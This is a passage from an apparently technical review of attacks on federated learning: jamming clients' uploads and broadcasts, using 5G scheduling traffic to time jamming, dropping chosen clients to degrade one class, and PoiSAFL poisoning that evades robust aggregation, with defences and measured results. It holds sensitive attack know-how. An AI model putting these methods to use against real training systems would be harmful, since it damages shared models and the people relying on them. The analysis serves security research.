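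The attacker can remove more clients with the same number of jams. This matters when each client holds different data, because 200 jams can eliminate four sources of data instead of two. The effect is larger for slower clients. With $s = 10$, ten jams remove a client from all 100 rounds of training.

How the server weights updates also affects whether four slow clients are a better target than two fast ones. The table shows each group's share of the total weight before the attack.

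| How the server weights updates | Four slow clients | Two fast clients |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every update | 29% | 29% |
| Average over the clients that report, with all slow clients reporting in the same rounds | 20% | 35% |
| Weights that correct for speed | 40% | 20% |

In the second row, the four fast clients split the weight in every other round, so each gets 25% of it. All ten clients split the weight in the remaining rounds. In the third row, each slow client's update counts twice, so every client has 10% of the total weight.

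Correcting participation bias gives more weight to each of a slow client's few transmissions, which makes slow clients more attractive targets for a jammer. Blocking one update from a client with $s = 5$ removes five rounds' worth of that client's influence.

Methods that measure the gaps between a client's contributions, such as FedSWE, can make up for occasional jamming. If a client knows that its last upload failed, it can count the longer gap and give its next change more weight. This does not help a client whose uploads never get through.

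### One missed broadcast lasts a whole interval

A slow client loads a new global model only after it has sent an update, so an attacker jamming broadcasts can also ignore those that arrive while the client is still training. If the client misses the broadcast it needs after sending an update, it trains for another full interval from its old local model.

For the slow client in the timeline near the start, suppose the attacker blocks $w_2$. The client trained on $w_0$ in rounds 1 and 2, and now continues from the resulting local model in rounds 3 and 4. Its next update arrives when the current global model is $w_3$, although the last global model it received was $w_0$. The staleness is 3 instead of 1. After $m$ missed broadcasts in a row, the staleness is

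$$(m+1)\,s - 1$$

| Update interval | Normal staleness | After one missed broadcast | After two missed broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 14 |

One jam delays a fast client by one round and a client with $s = 5$ by five rounds. A server that divides the weight of late updates by the square root of their age would also reduce the slower client's weight from 0.45 to 0.32.

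A client could remove most of this vulnerability by saving broadcasts that arrive during training, as DeFedAvg does with its receive buffer. The client with $s = 2$ would have $w_1$ in its buffer when the attacker blocked $w_2$, so its next update would have a staleness of 2 instead of 3. To isolate the client completely, the attacker would have to jam every broadcast, which is one jam per round however slow the client is.

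### How an attacker chooses targets

A client is an attractive target if its absence would harm the model a lot and blocking it takes little effort. A slow client with $s = 2$ can be as good a target as a fast client whose absence would do twice the harm. Shi and Sagduyu estimate this harm from the accuracy that each client's local model would have without an attack, or from observations of the radio spectrum.

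They compared their selection method with four other attack schemes. In their main example, where the attacker blocks uploads from four clients, accuracy fell to 72.3% with their method and to 93.4% with one of the other schemes. Accuracy without an attack was within one percentage point of 93.4% in both the equal-speed and the two-speed test, so blocking four clients can be almost harmless if the attacker chooses them poorly.

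Ranking clients one at a time can still mislead, because the damage from losing several clients is not simply the sum of the damage from losing each one. If two clients hold the only examples of one type of signal, losing either may do little harm, while losing both removes that type from the training data. In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025) studied groups of four to ten organisations and found that participants with similar data can substitute for one that drops out.

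An outside attacker would also have to learn when each client reports. Encryption hides the contents of an update but not necessarily its timing, and *FLINT* (2026) recovers the timing of training rounds on a 5G testbed from scheduling messages alone. Estimating how much worse the model would be without a client is harder, because that depends on data the attacker cannot see.

The attacker also chooses whether to jam the same clients throughout training or change targets from round to round. Shi and Sagduyu contradict themselves on this choice, ranking fixed and changing targets one way in their introduction and the opposite way in their table of results.

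The theory of expected weights suggests that blocking the same clients' uploads every round does more lasting damage than blocking uploads at random. Suppose an attacker blocks the uploads of four out of ten equally fast clients in each round. If it picks the four at random each time, every client reports in 60% of rounds on average, and all ten keep equal influence. Training becomes slower and noisier but still optimizes for the intended loss. If the attacker always blocks the same four, those clients have no influence on the global model.

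Random interruptions also give an isolated client frequent chances to recover. A client that misses each broadcast with a probability of 40% has only about a 1% chance of missing five in a row. Consistent with this, accuracy in the weed experiment by Huang and colleagues barely changed when the largest site dropped out completely in a random quarter of rounds. It fell by less than 15 percentage points even when the site missed three quarters of the rounds.

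### How reliable the measurements are

Shi and Sagduyu base their figures on one small simulation and do not report how much results vary between runs. In one case, jamming a single client raised accuracy to 96.2%, 1.8 percentage points higher than without an attack. The missing client's updates may have been harming the model, or the difference may be due to chance. Without repeated runs we cannot tell which, and small differences between clients or attack schemes mean little.

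The main effects are much larger than this. Blocking one client's uploads caused a loss of up to 9.6 points, blocking broadcasts up to 31.3, and the choice of which four clients' uploads to block changed the result by 21.1 points. The direction of these effects is therefore more credible than their exact size, which could differ a lot with hundreds of clients or another kind of data.

Later experiments on physical devices support the conclusion that the damage depends on the data. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) trained image models on CIFAR-10 for ten rounds, using small computers in place of drones. In rounds 5 to 8 they forced clients offline, starting with 20% and rising to as many as 80%. The attack on the faster devices was shorter and reached 60%.

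| Devices and data | Final accuracy without attack | Final accuracy with attack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Raspberry Pi clients, IID | 57.0% | 49.8% | 7.2 |
| Ten Raspberry Pi clients, non-IID | 55.4% | 39.6% | 15.8 |
| Seven Jetson clients, IID | 73.4% | 71.1% | 2.3 |
| Seven Jetson clients, non-IID | 76.3% | 68.4% | 7.9 |

Non-IID data made the loss about twice as large on the Raspberry Pis and more than three times as large on the faster Jetsons. These ratios are uncertain too. Uneven data normally make training harder, but without an attack the Jetsons did better on non-IID data than on IID data, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The models also had only a few rounds to recover after the attack.

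Sabo and colleagues then removed two Raspberry Pi clients that held large concentrations of particular classes. Final accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the model needed seven rounds to reach 49% accuracy, whereas the full group reached 50% by round 4. The researchers conclude that losing such "expert" clients is worse than losing random ones. But the two clients also held 31% of all the training data, which explains part of the slowdown.

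The timing of an interruption also matters. Stricker and colleagues let the organisation with the most data take part in only two of 20 rounds, either at the start, in the middle or at the end. The model improved while this organisation took part but lost most of the gain within a few rounds after it left. The final model was best when the organisation took part in the last two rounds.

This forgetting is a particular problem for slow clients. If a client with $s = 5$ misses one upload, ten rounds pass between its contributions, and by then the model may have lost much of what it learned from the earlier one. Blocking a few uploads near the end could therefore do more damage than one would expect from their small number. Shi and Sagduyu's cost rule does not capture this because it counts every blocked update equally.

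Jamming can also slow training without changing the final accuracy. In *DROPFL*, Qian, Shen and colleagues found that attacks that make clients drop out increased the number of rounds a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. An attacker who only wants to waste time and energy therefore does not need to find a client with unique data.

### Networks without a central server

In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each client trains on its own data, averages its model with those it receives, and uses the result in the next round. Information from distant clients arrives through the clients in between. Jamming a link can therefore cut off more than the two clients it joins if no other path connects the two sides.

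Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, tested this on distinguishing two types of radio signal, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their attacker tries to split the network into separate parts, first targeting the smallest set of links that would do so, then nodes with few neighbours.

They compared two attackers. One has unlimited range and blocks links in both directions. The other has two short-range jammers and blocks twice as many links, but each in only one direction, so both attackers block the same number of transmissions. This is a quarter of all transmissions in most networks and half in the five-node line. The table shows accuracy averaged over all nodes.

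| Network | No attack | All links blocked | Both directions, chosen links | Both directions, random links | One direction, chosen links | One direction, random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random locations | 94.9% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 76.8% | 93.0% |
| Line | 88.2% | 70.1% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 88.2% |
| Star | 84.3% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 64.1% | 83.9% |
| Ring | 84.1% | 63.7% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
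| Grid | 85.1% | 66.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

When the attacker chose which links to jam, blocking one direction did more damage than blocking both in every network. Shi and colleagues explain that the attacker no longer wastes jams on the return direction. The isolated client in the single-weight example suggests another reason. A node that cannot receive models keeps sending its own, which contains nothing from its neighbours. In the star network, blocking some links in one direction even gave a worse average than blocking every link, which left each node to train alone.

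Choosing links carefully did not always help the attacker. In the line network, random jamming in both directions did more harm than the designed attack, which cuts off the two end nodes and leaves the three in the middle connected. Two random cuts can split the line into groups of at most two nodes. In the same network, the short-range jammers at random positions missed every link, so the accuracy did not change.

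Average accuracy can also hide the worst-affected nodes. In the network with random locations, random jamming in both directions lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but left at least one node at 54.7%, little better than guessing. The time until training stops improving is an even less reliable measure of damage. In the grid, it fell from 842 rounds without an attack to 761 with the chosen links blocked, because training stopped improving earlier, at a worse result.

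The links in a vehicle network change constantly. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 100 vehicles that learned to recognise malicious floods of safety messages. The researchers cut the incoming connections of the vehicles that had reached the highest accuracy by training together.

| Jammed vehicles | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any vehicle |
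|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 69.5% |
| 30 | 76.9% | 68.7% |
| 50 | 74.1% | 56.0% |
| 70 | 71.9% | 47.5% |
| All | 68.1% | 47.2% |

The average falls gradually because information can travel through each vehicle's many changing neighbours. With all incoming connections cut, every vehicle trains alone, and those with the weakest local models lose the most from no longer sharing models.

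An attacker would not normally know which vehicles are most accurate, so Demir and colleagues also selected targets by properties that someone could observe over the air, such as the number of neighbours or the share of time a vehicle is connected. In this network, jamming 25 vehicles chosen this way lowered average accuracy to about 76%, slightly lower than jamming the 30 most accurate vehicles did.

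They also combined jamming with false training labels. Giving the 47 vehicles with the best local models entirely false labels lowered average accuracy to 66.2%, and jamming 25 vehicles as well lowered it to 48.4%. But when 70 vehicles had false labels, jamming 47 vehicles raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.2%. Jamming can stop models trained on false labels from spreading, so the two attacks sometimes work against each other.

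### Reducing the damage

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) names asynchronous protocols and coded computation as defences against jamming. Coded computation adds redundancy so the server can continue without some updates. If the attacker always blocks the same client, these defences are enough only if the redundancy or another client supplies the missing information.

The same limit applies to convergence guarantees, because a model can converge without having learned from a client whose updates never arrived. *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks* analyses an attacker who can change which clients to silence during training. It proves that simple variants of FedAvg and FedProx still converge, and that they do not require the fraction of silenced clients as an input.

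Restoring the connection avoids this problem. The survey also mentions fallback channels that bypass a jammed link, which would force the attacker to block two transmissions for every update. *R-SFLLM* (2024) works on the radio signal itself, for systems in which clients train only part of a language model and remote servers train the rest. It estimates the directions the jamming comes from and adjusts the antenna beams, the choice of users and the division of radio resources. In experiments, the language models BERT and RoBERTa performed almost as well as without jamming.

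*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022) examines an attacker who controls part of the wired network and drops selected clients' traffic. Radio defences do not help against this attacker. However a client is blocked, the server loses its test results as well as its updates if clients evaluate the global model on their own data. Stricker and colleagues found that when labels were spread very unevenly across clients, leaving the missing participant out of the evaluation made the model look better than it was. A test set that covers every client's kind of data would reveal the damage, but the server has to collect it before the attack begins.

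## Blocking traffic when the server waits and when it does not

Jamming a client's upload delays training if the server waits for every client; otherwise, training continues without that client's update. *FLINT*, published in July 2026, tests both cases. The researchers connected three different devices to a 5G base station and jammed uploads during federated training. They used a convolutional network, common in image recognition, and a recurrent network, which processes sequences such as sensor readings.

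### When the server waits

In synchronous training, jamming made rounds several times longer but hardly affected final accuracy.

| | Convolutional model | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average normal round | 44 s | 26 s |
| Average jammed round | 243 s | 195 s |
| Increase in total training time | 152% | 157% |
| Final accuracy without jamming | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Final accuracy with jamming | 89.4% | 90.5% |

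Jamming made the recurrent model's rounds 7.5 times as long and the convolutional model's 5.5 times as long. The recurrent model's ratio is higher mainly because its normal rounds are shorter, since jamming added only 169 seconds to them, compared with 199 for the convolutional model. The totals imply that the attacker jammed roughly a third of the convolutional model's rounds and a quarter of the recurrent model's. Rounds returned to their normal length as soon as the jamming stopped.

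Because the server waits, blocking one client delays all of them. The late update still starts from the current global model, so the server computes the same averages as it would without an attack, only later. The small differences in final accuracy are probably due to chance.

This result should hold for larger systems too if the server waits for every client, since one blocked client in a thousand then stalls the round just as one in three does. If a server instead invites 1,300 clients and closes the round after 1,000 reports, as Google's rule allows, an attacker must block more than 300 clients to delay the round. Blocking fewer causes no delay if the others report promptly, but the model loses the blocked clients' updates.

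A deadline has a similar effect, but Flower, an open-source federated learning framework, sets no deadline by default, according to its *Source code for flwr.server.server_config*.

Waiting protects accuracy only if the messages eventually get through. *Surviving the Edge* (Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues, 2026) tested Flower on simulated poor networks without an attacker. Losing up to 30% of data packets had no effect, because the network protocol sends lost packets again. Losses of 30–50% lowered accuracy by 0.3% but increased training time by 220%. Above 50%, training failed. It also failed when one-way delays exceeded five seconds, because connections timed out. Changing the timeout settings helped with long delays, but adjusting the protocol did almost nothing against packet loss. A strong enough jammer could therefore stop training even if the server waits.

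### When the server does not wait

In asynchronous training, jamming raised the model's loss on test data. The researchers first jammed the convolutional client from about update 16 to update 23. The loss rose to roughly 4 and returned close to normal within a few updates after the jamming stopped. Later, continuous jamming left the loss 6.66 above the baseline. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual measure for classification, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. An increase of 6.66 would mean that the model assigned high probability to wrong classes on many examples.

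The recurrent client responded more slowly. The researchers jammed it from about update 39 to update 45, but the loss kept rising for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped. It peaked near update 60 and then fell, ending 0.16 above the baseline. Loss averaged 1.47 above normal during the jamming and 0.83 above normal in the remaining updates, so much of the damage came when the attacker was inactive. But final accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming.

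A model with a single weight shows why the loss rises. Suppose the loss is lowest at 0 for two clients and at 1 for the third, so the weight normally settles around 1/3. If an attacker blocks the third client, a waiting server keeps its current model until that client's update arrives, while an asynchronous server continues with the other two. If each of their updates moves the weight a tenth of the way towards 0, seven updates move it from 0.33 to 0.16. Once the third client reports again, the weight starts to move back.

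This example matches the convolutional client's quick recovery but not the recurrent client's delayed peak. *FLINT* attributes the damage to stale and partial contributions. After the jamming, the blocked client may send an update based on a model at least seven versions old, compared with about two for three equally fast clients. The other clients then train on the model changed by this update, which could spread the damage. The experiment does not test this explanation, and with only one run, part of the later rise may be due to chance.

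The asynchronous test used only three clients, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of its size in larger systems. Blocking one of three clients removes a third of the participants, and perhaps the only source of some data, but the same attack might make no measurable difference among a thousand clients with similar data. *FLINT* reports no repeated runs or error bars for the jamming tests. It tested continuous jamming only on the convolutional client, so the effect on the recurrent client is unknown.

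The synchronous and asynchronous results are also hard to compare. Even without jamming, the recurrent model reached 91.8% accuracy in the synchronous test and 62.8% in the asynchronous one, so the tests must have differed in more than the waiting rule. For the convolutional model under continuous jamming, *FLINT* reports the loss but not the accuracy. A higher loss does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, since the recurrent model's loss ended higher while its accuracy barely changed.

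Asynchronous training can lose time too. *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, cut clients' Wi-Fi bandwidth by two thirds and measured how long the global model took to reach 90% accuracy.

| Attack | Extra time, convolutional model | Extra time, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| One client, synchronous training | 109% | 20% |
| Several clients, asynchronous training | 319% | 19% |

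The asynchronous server never waits, but it takes longer to reach the target accuracy if its updates are fewer, older or less varied. The attacker slowed more clients in the asynchronous test, so these figures do not show that asynchronous training is more fragile. An attack appears as lower accuracy if the experiment stops after a fixed number of updates, and as longer training time if it runs until the model reaches a target accuracy.

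### How radio scheduling reveals the training rhythm

Blocking a slow client takes little jamming only if the jammer knows when the client uploads. On a 5G network, the jammer can learn this from the base station's unencrypted scheduling messages, which specify when each device should send or receive data and how much. In synchronous training, a client's traffic follows a regular pattern: a burst of incoming data when the global model arrives, little traffic while the client trains, and a burst of outgoing data when it sends its update.

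The pattern also gives clues about the model, because larger models produce larger updates and different types of model take different amounts of time to train. The system in *FLINT* could distinguish convolutional, recurrent and transformer models from five minutes of scheduling data, with an F1 score of 0.93. This score combines the share of each type's examples that the system finds with the share of its labels that are right, and its maximum is 1.

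The system was much worse at recognising unfamiliar traffic, assigning 89% of it to one of the three known types instead of rejecting it. In a normal cell, an attacker would have to find the federated clients among many other phones, which the three-client test did not require.

It is also unclear how easily the method would work outside a testbed. Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau (2025), in *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?*, conclude that directional antennas, encryption and the need for special equipment make such attacks much harder, but they find no proof that the attacks are infeasible. One obstacle is that 5G scrambles scheduling messages with values that an outsider may not know. But scrambling is not encryption, and Windisch and Strufe (2026), in *5GDescrambler*, show how to reverse it without those values. Their method worked on equipment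 from two commercial vendors and on open-source systems. They say preventing this would require changing the 5G specification.

An attacker can jam a server that waits without knowing the type of model, because blocking any client's upload stalls the round. *FLINT* does not compare its attack with one that ignores the model type. Shuvo and colleagues do show that knowing the type helps an attacker who limits bandwidth. When the attacker mistook a convolutional model for a recurrent one, the extra time caused by the attack fell from 109% to 0.1% in synchronous training and from 319% to 40% in asynchronous training. The recurrent model normally used more bandwidth, so the mistaken attacker presumably left the convolutional client with enough.

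The defence tested in *FLINT* hides the size of updates. Each client compresses its update where possible and then adds meaningless data until the message reaches a fixed size.

| Model and message size | Still identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, 5 MB | 0% |
| Convolutional, 10 MB | 85.2% |
| Recurrent, 5 MB | 100% |
| Recurrent, 10 MB | 100% |

Overall, padding prevented correct identification in only 20.2% of cases, and it increased communication by 14–89%. It leaves the timing of downloads, training and uploads visible, so a jammer could still see when to act. The larger messages also take longer to send, giving the jammer more time to interfere.

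To hide the rhythm, clients would have to vary when they send updates or transmit dummy traffic. Shuvo and colleagues note that random timing often adds delay. A random delay on the slowest client lengthens the round in synchronous training, while in asynchronous training a delay makes the update more stale.

### Dropping the clients that carry one class

Blocking can also damage a model without slowing training or noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, the server selects ten clients at random each round and averages whatever updates arrive. An attacker on the network drops traffic from certain clients to make the model fail on one class of data. A government could use this to make a phone keyboard worse at predicting a minority language.

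The experiments used handwritten digits from EMNIST, clothing pictures from FashionMNIST, and DBPedia articles sorted into 14 topics. EMNIST had 100 clients and the other two datasets had 60 each. In the main tests, only 15 clients had examples of the target class, which made up at least half of their data, so the model's accuracy on that class depended on them.

This is also why dropping clients at random did little harm. With 60 clients, an average round includes 2.5 that hold the target class. Blocking five random clients removes about one that holds the class and four that don't, so the mix of data hardly changes, whereas blocking five that hold it removes a third of the target examples and much less of everything else.

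The table shows accuracy on the target class at the end of training, averaged over four trials. In each attack, the attacker drops five clients at a time.

| Dataset | No attack | Random clients | Known holders | Attacker identifies clients, no encryption | Attacker identifies clients, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 66% | 74% | 78% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 32% | 23% | 38% |
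| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 1% | 6% |

In the last two columns, the attacker does not know in advance which clients hold the target class. It joins the training as an ordinary client, receives each new global model, and tests the model on its own examples of that class. Without encryption, it can also test each client's update separately. After 30 rounds, this identified all 15 clients holding the class on DBPedia and about 14 on EMNIST.

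Encryption hides individual updates, but the attacker can still see who took part in a round and whether the next global model improved on the target class. Clients that often take part in rounds where it improved are likely to hold data from that class. After 30 rounds, this method identified 10 of the 15 holders on DBPedia but fewer than five on EMNIST. The researchers suggest that on harder tasks, the model forgets a class more quickly when no holder takes part, which makes the holders easier to spot.

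Encryption therefore offered little protection on DBPedia and much more on EMNIST. When the attacker dropped 15 clients at a time, accuracy under encryption fell to 71% on EMNIST, 1% on FashionMNIST and 0% on DBPedia. Dropping 15 random clients left accuracy at 82%, 50% and 45%, respectively.

On FashionMNIST and DBPedia, the attacker facing unencrypted traffic did more damage than the one that knew the holders from the start. The first attacker ranks clients by how much their updates help the target class and can revise its choice every round, so it probably blocked the most useful holders. With only four trials, small differences may be due to chance.

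An attacker does not need to see the whole network. On FashionMNIST with encryption, an attacker that could observe only 20 of the 60 clients reduced target accuracy by 43.6% relative to training without an attack. At that rate, an accuracy of 55% would fall to about 31%. The result depends on which clients the attacker can see, because it cannot block clients that hold the target data if it does not see them. A network operator in one region could be well placed to attack if the people with a certain kind of data live there.

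Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average when traffic was encrypted and 3.9% when it was not. If a model fails completely on one of 14 equally common classes, its overall accuracy falls by at most about seven percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

### Selecting the remaining clients more often

In the study's defence, UpSampling, the server uses the attacker's identification method to find the clients whose updates improve accuracy on the target class, then doubles their chance of selection. On one DBPedia topic, the attack lowered accuracy from 87% to 17%, and UpSampling raised it to 96%.

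The defence was less effective on EMNIST. The table below covers attacks on unencrypted traffic, with a different target class from the DBPedia example above. The attacker blocked two thirds of the holders on EMNIST and one third on the other datasets. The expected numbers of holders per round are calculated assuming that the attacker blocks only holders and the server identifies all the remaining ones.

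| Dataset and number of holders | Expected holders per round: normal / attacked / defended | Target accuracy: normal / attacked / defended |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 9 | 0.9 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 66% / 18% / 44% |
| EMNIST, 15 | 1.5 / 0.5 / 1.0 | 80% / 50% / 71% |
| FashionMNIST, 15 | 2.5 / 1.7 / 3.3 | 47% / 36% / 62% |
| DBPedia, 15 | 2.5 / 1.7 / 3.3 | 54% / 10% / 82% |

Selecting the remaining holders twice as often more than replaces the lost updates if a third of holders are missing, but not if two thirds are. This explains why accuracy rose above its normal level on FashionMNIST and DBPedia but not on EMNIST. Part of the gain therefore comes from training more on a rare class, which would help even without an attack. If the attacker blocks every holder, the server has none left to select.

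When traffic is encrypted, the server has an advantage because it can see individual updates and the attacker cannot. In this setting, with nine holders on EMNIST, UpSampling raised target accuracy from 52% under attack to 76%, above the normal 66%. Secure aggregation removes the advantage by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but UpSampling still raised target accuracy to 67%, just above normal.

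UpSampling alone was not enough against an attacker that also controlled clients and sent false updates. On the DBPedia topic where accuracy had been 96% with UpSampling, it was only 3% under this attack. Adding clipping, a defence that limits the size of each update, raised accuracy to 94%. UpSampling with clipping reached only 31% on EMNIST with nine holders and unencrypted traffic.

The server also has to know which class needs protection and have examples of it. It cannot protect every group at once, since selecting some clients more often means selecting others less. Client selection can also cause problems. In *Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* (2025), two selection methods produced biased models when transmissions failed and data were non-IID, and a third never reached a stable model.

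The study does not test what happens when the holders are slow. A synchronous server that selects them more often would have longer rounds. If every client already trains continuously, an asynchronous server cannot get more updates from a slow client by selecting it more often.

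## Poisoning that passes for lateness: the PoiSAFL experiments

An attacker who controls some of the clients can send false updates instead of blocking traffic, and the attack works if the server cannot tell these updates from honest ones. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that semi-asynchronous training makes this easier for two reasons. First, honest late updates differ so much from fresh ones that a defence must tolerate a wide range of updates, which makes false ones harder to detect. Second, slow clients have more influence when the server buffers updates than when it applies them one at a time, so an attacker who takes over slow clients can do more damage. The researchers designed an attack, also called PoiSAFL, and tested it against eight defences.

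### How late updates give cover

Suppose a model has a single weight, which has risen by 1 in each of the last five rounds, from 0 to 5. Every honest client adds about 1 to the version it started from. A client that started from the newest version sends about 6, and one that started five versions ago sends about 1. To keep the late client's work, the server has to accept values from 1 to 6. A malicious client can then send 1 in every round, which pulls the weight back down but looks no more unusual than an honest late value.

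Pang and colleagues looked for this effect on FashionMNIST with 60 clients. They used IID data so that large differences between updates would come from lateness, not the data. They plotted the updates that the server held in one round without an attack, reducing each to a point in two dimensions. Semi-asynchronous updates were much more spread out than synchronous ones, although the plot covers only one round and gives no measure of the spread.

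Kang and Li (2024), in *AsyncFilter*, had found a similar pattern with 500 clients training on MNIST. Updates clustered by staleness, with a different centre for each level. Even with IID data, updates from different model versions differed more from each other than false updates did from genuine ones. Kang and Li also tested FLDetector, a defence for synchronous training that ignores staleness. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under all four attacks they tried, and without an attack it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1%. It had probably rejected useful honest updates.

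These clusters also suggest how a server could tell false updates from late ones, because it knows which version each client started from. In the single-weight example, a malicious client that received version 5 and sends 1 has changed the weight by −4, while every honest client, fresh or late, has changed it by about +1. The false update stands out if the server compares changes instead of whole models, or if it compares each update only with others of the same staleness, as Kang and Li's defence does. In a real model, late clients' changes also differ from fresh clients' changes, but probably by less than their whole models differ.

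### Slow attackers and the buffer

Pang and colleagues made the slowest 20% of clients malicious to test whether a buffer helps slow attackers. In one attack, these clients trained on false labels. In another, they reversed the signs of their models' weights. Training ran for 150 rounds, and the attack began at round 100. Both attacks lowered accuracy more in semi-asynchronous training than in asynchronous training.

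But an asynchronous round contains only one update, while a semi-asynchronous round contains many. In the paper's main experiments, the 60 clients need between 1 and 6 units of time per update, spread evenly, and the server changes the model after every unit. With ten clients at each speed, the average number of updates per round is

$$10\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac16\right) = 24.5$$

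The 12 slowest clients send about two of the updates in each semi-asynchronous round. If the test of slow attackers used the same speeds, the attackers sent about 100 false updates in 50 semi-asynchronous rounds and only about four, on average, in 50 asynchronous rounds, which was about 8% of all updates in both cases.

Over the same time, the two servers would receive the same number of updates from each client. The greater damage may therefore come from the larger number of updates per round, not from slow clients having a larger share of influence. Comparing the servers over equal times would show which.

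### Late in content, early in arrival

In the main experiments, the attacker controls 12 of the 60 clients, including at least one of the fastest, and wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. The attacker can see how often every client takes part, but cannot see the honest clients' data or models and does not know which defence the server uses.

PoiSAFL keeps false updates close to the range that the server must accept from honest stragglers. The attacker uses earlier models from a fast client it controls to estimate the stalest honest update's loss and distance from the current global model. These estimates set limits on each false update. The distance limit is slightly stricter than the estimate, but the loss limit is 2.5 times the estimate, so a false model may perform considerably worse than an honest late one. The false model must also make confident predictions, because some defences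 treat uncertain ones as a sign of fabrication.

The malicious clients also report as often as the fastest honest client, however slow their own devices are, because the attacker prepares their updates on separate hardware. Pang and colleagues assume this hardware is faster than any honest client. The false updates therefore resemble late ones but always arrive on time. Their staleness is 1, the lowest possible value as the paper counts it, so a server that discounts old updates gives them full weight.

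### What reporting every round is worth

Pang and colleagues do not report what share of the updates comes from the attacker, but their set-up allows a calculation. Suppose the 48 honest clients are evenly spread, with eight at each speed. They send $8 \times 2.45 = 19.6$ updates per round on average, while the 12 malicious clients send 12. The attacker's share is

$$\frac{12}{12 + 19.6} \approx 38\%$$

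If the server divides each update's weight by its staleness, an honest client with interval $s$ has an average weight of $1/s^2$ per round. The honest clients' total weight per round is then

$$8\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{25} + \tfrac1{36}\right) \approx 11.9$$

and the attacker has $12/(12+11.9)$, or about 50%, of the weight with only 20% of the clients. With the square-root discount that FedBuff uses, the share is about 45%.

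The median doesn't use these weights, but false values making up 38% of the total are enough to move it a long way. If all 12 false values for a model weight are lower than the honest ones, the overall median falls about a fifth of the way up the honest values, which is where the late clients' values are in the single-weight example. The trimmed mean has the same problem, because after the server removes the 12 lowest and 12 highest values, the remaining ones are all from the lower part of the honest range.

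An attacker whose clients report every round also needs fewer of them to send a majority of the updates. In this set-up, about 29% of the clients would send half. Pang and colleagues found that PoiSAFL ruined the global model under every defence they tested with a high share of malicious clients (up to 40%). At 40%, the attacker would send about 62% of the updates, more than the median can withstand.

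### Accuracy lost under each defence

The main experiments used three image datasets: FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs. The attack ran during the last 50 rounds of training. Pang and colleagues measured the drop from the best accuracy without an attack to the final accuracy with one, averaged over three runs. They also tested six earlier attacks.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on FashionMNIST with IID data, from 89–90% without an attack. The last column shows a version of PoiSAFL for an attacker who knows the type of defence and leaves out unnecessary disguises.

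| Defence | What the server does | Strongest earlier attack | PoiSAFL | PoiSAFL, defence known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 7.13 | 58.79 | 79.04 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 11.79 | 36.16 | 79.52 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks large updates | 2.32 | 12.73 | 69.32 |
| FLARE | Gives less weight to models whose second-to-last layer behaves unusually | 21.78 | 22.94 | 50.27 |
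| AFLGuard | Rejects updates far from one computed on trusted data | 0.22 | 17.64 | 38.41 |
| LFR | Removes models that raise the loss on trusted data | 0.64 | 47.81 | 79.45 |
| Efilter | Removes models with uncertain predictions on trusted data | 4.94 | 48.36 | 79.59 |
| Sageflow | Removes uncertain models and gives less weight to those with a high loss | 0.86 | 28.23 | 79.43 |

A drop of 79 points leaves an accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

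In the other settings, the drops were as follows. Each cell gives PoiSAFL first, then the strongest earlier attack.

| Defence | FashionMNIST, non-IID | GTSRB, IID | GTSRB, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 65.83 / 8.16 | 23.80 / 2.99 | 17.39 / 5.94 | 56.66 / 14.78 |
| Trimmed mean | 22.28 / 22.23 | 16.83 / 2.92 | 18.60 / 5.93 | 31.48 / 18.06 |
| Norm clipping | 78.48 / 0.54 | 23.24 / 9.05 | 11.59 / 0.55 | 15.43 / 13.73 |
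| FLARE | 29.37 / 19.90 | 16.34 / 22.81 | 15.38 / 26.05 | 21.61 / 46.45 |
| AFLGuard | 20.24 / 1.57 | 15.70 / 0.43 | 8.18 / 8.06 | 14.06 / 7.65 |
| LFR | 51.18 / 1.66 | 10.97 / 0.18 | 12.23 / 4.69 | 30.13 / 18.66 |
| Efilter | 77.92 / 17.84 | 14.17 / 1.79 | 19.92 / 5.32 | 35.64 / 8.64 |
| Sageflow | 60.85 / 1.60 | 10.97 / 1.08 | 14.61 / 2.50 | 17.24 / 1.09 |

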